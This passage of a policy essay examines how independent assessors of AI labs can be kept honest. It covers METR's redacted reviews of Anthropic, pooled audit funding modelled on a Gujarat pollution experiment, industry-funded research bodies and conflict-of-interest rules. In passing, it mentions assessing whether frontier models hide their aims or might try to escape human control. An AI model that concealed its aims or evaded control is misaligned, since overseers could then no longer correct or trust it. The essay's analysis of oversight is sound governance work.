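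METR had little formal protection when it wrote this review, because Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed publication. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. This is decent evidence that METR can be blunt about Anthropic and that Anthropic will tolerate it.

METR also hasn't visibly lost access over its criticism. After the critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR access for a much deeper assessment in August, and it announced employee-like access five days before METR published the October review. In the condition for softening, *d* therefore looks small at Anthropic so far. But vetoed reviews may leave no trace, so the published ones could give too favorable a picture. Anthropic was also publicly promoting independent evaluation throughout the autumn, so silencing its best-known evaluator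 then would have been unusually embarrassing.

### More access and less evidence

In November METR published the result of its long assessment inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

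Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The stated purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly, because doing so would have revealed the confidential information. It did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

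Anthropic's reason is plausible in this case. A detailed account of how one lab has doubled its pace would interest every other lab, and might speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the redactions also stop outsiders from checking whether METR interpreted the evidence well. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another competent assessor might have reached a noticeably different conclusion.

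Readers can assess the part of the estimate that comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It is much harder for readers to assess METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the change.

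Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that the report still persuaded many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. Those readers were relying heavily on METR's judgement, which Buck calls evidence-laundering. This may be the best option available when the alternative is to learn nothing, but it means that readers' confidence in the report now depends a lot on METR's reputation.

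The October and November reports suggest a trade-off between how much an assessor sees and how much of its evidence readers can check. In October METR saw little beyond one internal document, and Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review. In November METR saw far more, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Suppose an assessor with little access learns 10 important facts and can publish 9, while one with deep access learns 40 and can publish 15. Readers learn more from the second report, and its conclusion is probably better, but they have to take much more of it on trust. Labs that expand access without loosening redaction will move assessments further in this direction.

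Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on assessors' private judgement in this way. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because the science of loss-of-control risk is still immature. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can work confidentially because accountants have agreed what a correct set of accounts looks like, but researchers can't agree on standards for AI risk while the evidence stays private.

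This seems to be a good argument for publishing as much evidence as possible, especially about methods and past incidents, but it is less persuasive against confidential assessment, which Cotra also thinks is valuable. Some evidence will stay secret whatever researchers prefer, and it is better for METR to see it than for nobody outside Anthropic to.

### A factor of two

METR's access did let it correct the public record on one point. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

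METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". Both phrases are technically true of 1.97, so an assessor who checked only for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

The wording also mattered to a safety commitment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had less reason to suspect this. METR could raise the point because it had seen the private version and Anthropic let it publish the criticism.

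### What disclosing the limits can do

A right to disclose redactions is probably more valuable than it looks. If a lab removes an awkward finding, the assessor can at least warn readers not to rely too heavily on the report on that point. Without that right, nobody outside would know that anything was missing.

OpenAI has moved in this direction. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release in June, METR tested it under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post (METR, 2026). A communications team's job includes protecting the company's image, even if a legal team might worry mostly about secrets. Under the November terms, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact something simply because it is unfavourable.

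Before its pilot with OpenAI began, Apollo Research announced that its access would be restricted, that OpenAI could request redactions even of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and that it couldn't freely publish what employees said. Its two reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to this openness an essential part of the pilot. These disclosures make it harder for Apollo to oversell its findings, since anyone can compare the findings with the announced restrictions.

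Even when a lab discloses that something is missing, readers can't tell why. Suppose that out of 100 reports, a lab redacts real secrets from 40 and embarrassing findings from another 10. A reader who sees a redaction knows only that it has a 20% chance of hiding something embarrassing. If secrets were rare, a redaction would look suspicious, and the lab would avoid making one without good cause. Because frontier labs have so many real secrets, they can hide the occasional embarrassing finding among them with little harm to their reputation.

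Someone who can read the full version could fix this. Transluce's arrangement gives that role to the Safety and Security Committee, which could in principle tell the public whether OpenAI's redactions were justified. A government body or a second assessor would be more convincing because it would have no loyalty to OpenAI. It would only need to confirm that the redacted passages were secrets, without publishing them.

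### Independence by permission

Academic researchers faced many of the same problems when they studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta let a group of 17 outside academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, work with its own researchers on large experiments with consenting users. In one, the researchers replaced Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

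The academics had strong formal rights. They took no pay from Meta, although Meta covered the costs of the research. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plans and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication of the results. The team also registered its plans in advance, so neither side could quietly drop an analysis after seeing an unwelcome result.

Meta controlled the raw data and the systems that produced it. Its own employees analyzed individual users' data, partly to protect privacy. They also knew much better than the academics what data existed, which gave them influence over what the project could study.

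Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the project's independence as "independence by permission" and didn't think it should be a model for future work between companies and academics.

The project's papers describe safeguards against such doubts. The academics were unpaid, registered their plans and controlled the text, and Meta had no veto. These are good answers to the fear that Meta suppressed or altered a result, and Wagner's praise for the work suggests that they succeeded. They don't answer Wagner's deeper objection that, although the academics could publish whatever they found, Meta had decided whether there would be a project at all and knew better than they did which questions they could answer with its data.

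Meta's control over the platform also caused trouble later. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the election, while the experiment was running. The changes reduced how much untrustworthy news people saw, so the comparison may not show what Facebook's feed does in normal times. A lab could unintentionally create the same problem if its staff monitored their agents more carefully while the assessors were in the building.

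METR has better access than the Meta academics but weaker rights to publish. It examined Anthropic's internal data directly, and it can run its own searches and experiments at OpenAI. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review and did redact most of the best evidence from the November report, whereas Meta couldn't block a paper. Wherever a lab still holds a veto, it would be an easy improvement to adopt a rule like Meta's, which lets the lab remove specific secrets but not block a conclusion.

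Registering plans in advance would be harder to copy. An assessor looking for unexpected behaviour can't list every analysis before it starts, and a rigid plan would defeat much of the purpose of being inside the lab. Transluce's promise to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses is a reasonable substitute, although readers still won't learn about questions that Transluce didn't know to ask.

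## Funding that passes through an intermediary

A lab that hires its own assessor chooses the assessor, sets the fee and decides whether to hire it again. Labs could instead pay into a common fund and leave these decisions to somebody else, who would also pay the assessors and check their work. According to research cited in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay the auditor has significant benefits. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", as reported in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

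The best evidence on whether this works comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The scheme had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

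These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

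The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
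3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

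The researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the plants didn't pay for these audits. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a plant no longer chooses or pays its auditor. It can't show whether an industry would keep paying into a fund if it disliked the auditors' reports.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants from both groups. Auditors working under the old rules had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

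| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but a remaining gap between the auditors' particulate readings and the colleges' suggests that some false reporting continued.

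Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that reports of compliance were 18 percentage points less common at plants under the new rules. This is probably the most important result for other industries, because it means that the same firms became more honest when they no longer lost business for it, and that the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

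Actual pollution fell too. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers have good reasons to think the high readings were real.

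The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when plants were less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when they exceeded it tenfold. So accurate reports reduced pollution because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. A pool that produced accurate reports on AI labs would have less effect if nobody could penalise a lab for what the reports contained.

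### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers changed four things at once because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody checked the readings, an auditor could collect the fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the plant.

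We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the 80% came from paying through a pool and how much from the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor working under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules once they realised that checks could happen there too.

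For AI, the pool would be easier to copy than the repeat measurements. Two assessors can run the same benchmark on the same model, just as two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, so a fund could check a sample of benchmark results and pay for accuracy. It is much less clear how the fund would check METR's opinion that a lab's safeguards deserve little credit for keeping risk low. A second assessor could give another opinion, but if the two disagreed, nobody would know which one should get the bonus for accuracy.

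The problem in Gujarat was also cruder. Auditors there were making up readings, and rules that stop this won't necessarily do much to keep assessors from softening their wording. I would guess that a funding pool for AI assessments would help, but by less than 80%.

### Two research bodies that industry paid for

The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the effects might fade, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. Two American research bodies provide longer-term evidence on industry money that passes through an intermediary.

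The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies how air pollution affects people's health. An independent board governs HEI. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees its studies, and another reviews the finished work. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) states that the institute has complete autonomy in setting priorities and reaching conclusions, regardless of who funds it.

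The dispute over the Six Cities study tested that autonomy. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 adults and 14,000 children in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, and linked fine particles in the air to early death. The finding supported tighter limits on pollution, and industry groups attacked it. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and wouldn't release the raw data. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters in Washington in 1997, working for an industry-backed group, who wore white lab coats and held signs that read "Harvard, release the data!"

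The EPA, industry and nongovernmental organisations called for an independent reanalysis, and the Health Effects Institute organised one. According to the institute, a team under Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested whether the results held under other statistical models. In 250 records, the team found two errors in dates of death and two in causes of death. It confirmed the original findings, along with those of a larger study by the American Cancer Society.

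The institute thus dealt with much the same problem that confidential evidence creates at AI labs. Critics couldn't see the data, but a team that Harvard hadn't chosen had access to it and published its methods and conclusions.

The case is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because one of the institute's funders, the EPA, wanted the finding to hold up. The vehicle makers who also helped fund the institute may have had less at stake than the groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries, which Inside Climate News reports led the effort to discredit the research.

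Tobacco companies had their own research body, the Council for Tobacco Research, whose board of scientific advisers selected independent scientists for grants and promised them "complete scientific freedom". But SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* describes a second kind of grant, called a Special Project, which company lawyers handled without going through the board. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents from Brown and Williamson and other tobacco companies to examine how lawyers helped select research and how the industry used the results to influence policy.

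SourceWatch also argues that the companies didn't need to interfere with ordinary grants if the council picked friendly scientists who depended on further grants. SourceWatch is a campaigning wiki, so its account of motives deserves some caution, but any repeat donor creates the incentive it describes.

### Which differences mattered

Both bodies had respected scientists as advisers, so that alone wasn't enough to ensure independence. The tobacco council's most damaging feature was probably the lawyers' separate route, which let the companies commission work they wanted while the advisory board made the whole organisation look respectable. An AI fund could guard against this by putting every project through the same selection process and publishing the full list.

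The Health Effects Institute also had two funders with conflicting interests. The EPA would have had reason to complain if the institute had understated the harm from exhaust, and vehicle makers would have had reason to complain if it had exaggerated it. None of the tobacco council's funders would have minded if it understated the harm from cigarettes. A pool funded by several AI labs looks more like the tobacco council, because although the labs compete, none of them gains from a finding that all frontier models are dangerous.

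The separate review committee also helps, because scientists who picked a study have some stake in its success. The institute also studied the question that industry and government were fighting about. This matters because a body can do sound, independent science for decades without threatening its funders if it never studies the questions that are awkward for them.

It is hard to say how much the structure mattered compared with what the funders wanted. Companies that want research to protect them from regulation will build a body with a way to bypass the scientists, so the structure may partly result from the funders' motives. Still, a fund's rules are visible from the start, whereas its funders' motives often become clear only when somebody obtains their internal documents.

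### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. It started with a little over $10 million, about half a percent of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend on their evaluation work. The fund makes research grants and doesn't assign assessors to labs, though some grantees also assess labs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which together received more than $5 million. They include Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic.

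At first an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the labs' own Frontier Model Forum took over. This removed the main barrier between the labs and the choice of grantees, though nobody seems to have intended it to gain control, and it may have been the quickest way to keep the grants going. The Forum says the 11 projects came through a rigorous review of over 100 proposals, but it does not say who reviewed them.

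The fund's future is also unclear. The Frontier Model Forum says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks, and it mentions no plan to raise more. If the labs stop contributing, the fund will end without anyone having to close it.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, and several philanthropies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Amazon and Anthropic provide computing as well.

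The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, who chose 60. This arrangement limits the labs' influence better than the AI Safety Fund's current one, because a government body runs the process and the labs supply only part of the money.

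Labs can still influence the project in some ways. A panel of expert advisers guides its direction and research focus. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the panel includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of the other advisers are academics with no obvious reason to favour a lab. The bigger concern may be the institute itself, which tells potential recruits that its staff have "priority access to top models" and so depends on the labs for access, much as assessors do.

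The UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round in the summer after it announced the 60 grants. Its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Government funding can therefore also be unreliable for researchers who hope to extend their projects.

### Proposals for a common assessment fund

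The pool in Gujarat chose and paid the people who assessed a particular company. Neither of these funds does this, but two proposals would.

Tech Policy Press published a plan in July 2025 for frontier labs to put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, or between $10 million and $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between labs and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Contributions would be voluntary, at least at first, and the plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The plan cites Meridian's independent management as a precedent, though Meridian had announced its closure by then.

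*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compulsory fund instead. One public or nonprofit body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from AI companies and assign the work, with an independent committee overseeing its choices. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would get no extra pay for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

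This plan also includes a version of Gujarat's repeat measurements. The fund would keep a reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto, and the oversight body would inspect a sample of finished work. The weakness is that most of these bodies don't exist yet. Some of the people who wrote the plan also work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from such a fund.

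| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Tech Policy Press plan | Kalkar and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Four AI companies and philanthropies | Governments, companies and philanthropies | Mainly AI companies, voluntarily | AI companies, by law |
| Who selects | Frontier Model Forum, previously Meridian | UK institute with expert reviewers and a moderation board | The fund, under an independent nonprofit | A separate administrator with an independent committee |
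| How long the money lasts | Until the current sum runs out | One round so far | As long as companies contribute | As long as the law requires fees |
| Who can end it | The Forum, or funders by giving no more | The institute, or funders by giving no more | The companies | Legislators |

Governments are currently increasing the demand for audits faster than they are changing who picks the auditor. Stan reports that the companies in the White House accord, which include Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as the three leading labs, will hire their own auditors. An Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028, and it also lets them choose the auditor. This is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the law required audits and each plant hired its own auditor.

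The labs may eventually build an intermediary themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. The body's independence would depend mostly on who appoints its board. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies no role in governing the fund.

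### Capture of the pool

A pooled fund can shift financial pressure from the assessor to the fund's administrator without removing it. Suppose five labs each pay $20 million a year into a voluntary fund, which pays an assessor $5 million to examine one of them. Under a direct contract, a lab angered by a report could withdraw the whole $5 million. If it leaves the fund instead, and the fund cuts every assessor's budget equally, the assessor loses only $1 million. But the administrator loses $20 million, so it has more to fear from a harsh report than the assessor does and might quietly choose a more lenient assessor next time.

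An intermediary is more independent of a lab when the lab can't take its money back. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end early. However, the money was meant to last six years, and the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A compulsory fee offers stronger protection. American public companies have to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and can't opt out if they dislike its work.

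Compulsory fees need a government to impose them, and governments have their own preferences. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted to protect American labs, or punish one, could put similar pressure on a public fund. Giving fixed terms to the people who choose assessors would make this harder, and so would mixing public and private money, as the Health Effects Institute does.

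### Speed and expertise

The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the 11 grantees in December 2025. A wait of roughly a year is tolerable for research but too long for assessing a model that a lab wants to release next month. *Auditing large language models* (2023) raises a similar worry about having a government agency approve high-risk systems, which could make audits more uniform but also cause longer delays.

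Most of the delay is avoidable, because a fund can choose its assessors before it knows which model they will examine. In Gujarat, the researchers invited all certified auditors at the start of each year to take part, and then allocated plants among them. An AI fund could likewise keep a list of approved assessors with security checks and contracts already in place, and assign one when a lab begins training a model.

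Random assignment would be harder to copy. Any certified auditor in Gujarat could take the required samples, but few organisations can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its aims, and fewer still can also judge whether it would help someone make a pathogen. If only two assessors are qualified, choosing between them at random offers little protection. New assessors also need time to learn how a lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for financial auditors and suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better in complex settings. The fund could assign an assessor to a lab for perhaps three years, as long as the lab had no say in what happened afterwards.

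A fund might even improve the supply of expertise. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the money for training, shared methods and new entrants, which no single lab has much reason to pay for.

### Access stays with the labs

When an intermediary pays for the research, the lab still controls access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing that access. A lab that couldn't choose its assessor could still give an unwelcome one a slower connection, fewer documents and less helpful staff.

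Gujarat's experience is discouraging, even though the plants had much less freedom than AI labs do. Plants that didn't file an audit could be closed or lose their water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed nothing in each year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. The researchers also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules avoided filing. Plants in both groups knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day.

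A pool would therefore work better alongside a legal right of access. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to review a firm, make the firm pay for the review, and punish it for obstruction. Without such powers, an assessor with independent funding may still have little to tell the public. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models on questions that Google couldn't see. AVERI took no payment for the work and accepts no cash from frontier labs, although it accepts free use of their models. Google received the results in confidence, and neither organisation published a safety score.

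## Staff moves and conflict-of-interest rules

An assessor with independent funding and a legal right of access would still have to compete with the labs for staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and many people who assess models could get jobs building them. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top labs, but as a nonprofit it can't match the equity they offer.

Suppose a job at a lab would pay an evaluator an extra $2 million over four years. If a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that job from 20% to 10%, the report costs the evaluator $200,000 on average. The evaluator's managers may not know about this conflict of interest, since few people tell their boss they are looking for work elsewhere. But a harsh report could instead raise the chance of a job offer, because labs need people who can find flaws.

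People who move from a lab to an assessor bring useful knowledge, such as where the lab keeps its logs and which managers make the decisions. But they may still own shares in the lab, or assess a safeguard they helped build. Some will go easy on former colleagues, while others left because they were unhappy and will be harder on the lab than a stranger would.

Friendship, unlike money, can bias an evaluation without anyone gaining anything. An evaluator who has dinner every week with the engineer behind a safeguard will probably hear the best case for it, and may find it unpleasant to write that it doesn't work. Disclosure forms are poorly suited to friendships, because the closeness of a friendship is much harder to state than the number of shares someone owns.

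### The case against METR

Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because, as METR has disclosed, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR works from a shared research centre called Constellation. Gyges argues that an accounting firm's managers matter as well as the accountants on the job, because the managers control the accountants' careers and might have their own history with the client's managers. An evaluator with no friends at Anthropic could therefore still hesitate if their boss had several friends there.

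Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, the foundation whose main donors invested early in Anthropic. Gyges also says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded, and suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. No such understanding is needed to explain the funding, because Coefficient funds so much of the field that its money would reach METR by some route anyway.

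The argument about social ties is stronger, and METR could act on it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. This is a good idea, because accountants are used to asking about personal relationships, including who has lived together, and most of them don't belong to the AI safety community. The firm could publish how many evaluators had close ties to the lab they were assessing, without naming anyone. METR could also afford to move out of Constellation, though its staff might then hear less about other researchers' work.

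AI companies and safety officials are right that the field is small and that people from labs are well suited to evaluating models. An accounting firm can replace a conflicted accountant within a day because there are many others, but a rule excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave nobody able to judge whether its models are hiding their aims. This justifies tolerating the ties only for now, because assessors could train more people from fields such as computer security and statistics, whose friends mostly work outside the labs.

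METR's harsh October review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that friendship hasn't softened its findings.

### Analysts who change sides

Credit rating analysts also get job offers from the companies they judge. Two studies of what this does to their ratings seem to disagree.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company, because a company that is growing and hiring might also deserve a better rating. Relative to this benchmark, the analysts became more generous to their future employers before they left. They did not become more generous to the other companies they rated, so a general change in their outlook is unlikely to explain the result.

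In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) studied analysts who rated securities made from mortgages and other loans. Analysts who later joined investment banks, which assemble and sell such securities, were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Accuracy also improved when a job at a bank became more likely. This is probably because banks wanted skilled analysts, which gave those who hoped to leave a reason to show their skill.

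Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Cornaggia and colleagues looked only at analysts' ratings of their future employers, while Kempf measured accuracy across an analyst's work. If two of the 50 securities an analyst rates come from a future employer, the analyst can be generous about those two and careful with the other 48, and still look accurate overall.

The combination is less reassuring for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and an evaluator may spend most of a year inside one of them. A likely future employer could then account for half of the evaluator's work instead of a twenty-fifth.

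Banning moves to labs would remove the incentive that Kempf found and make assessors less attractive to work for. It would be better to take evaluators off a lab's assessment as soon as they start discussing a job with the lab, and to recheck their recent work if they leave to join it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires American rating agencies to do a similar recheck. When an analyst joins a company they helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary.

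### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Its chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set four rules that people often propose copying for AI:

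- Auditors can't sell certain other services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. They can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves.
- The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.
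- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Public companies pay for it through compulsory fees, and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members.

The waiting period would need changes to work for AI. A company that hires its auditor's staff into one of these jobs too soon has to find a new auditor, which is inconvenient but feasible. Under the same rule, a lab could get rid of a demanding assessor by hiring one of the assessor's evaluators into a senior job. It would be safer to make the evaluator wait before joining the lab, and to pay them in the meantime.

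### Did audits get better?

The evidence is weakest for the limit on non-audit services. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company can survive is supposed to say so in the audit report, which the company usually wants to avoid. Auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to give this warning.

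Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) asked in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* whether companies that bought more services from their auditor had to correct their accounts more often. They found no significant link for financial computer system design or internal audit work, both of which the Act had banned. Companies that bought more tax services, which the Act still allows, had fewer corrections. Only miscellaneous services were linked to more corrections.

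These results make it less likely that selling other services corrupts most audits, but they don't show that the ban was a mistake. An auditor might be honest with 999 clients and fail badly with the one that pays it most, and a study of averages would probably miss this. Companies that buy a lot of tax advice may also be more careful about their accounts in the first place.

Findings on audit partner rotation are mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected companies' draft accounts more often in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner presumably knew that someone else would soon look at the work. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used data from the American audit oversight board,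 found no sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little benefit from the new partner's fresh perspective. Audit teams worked more hours after a change of partner.

Research on the waiting period also conflicts. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found little evidence of this.

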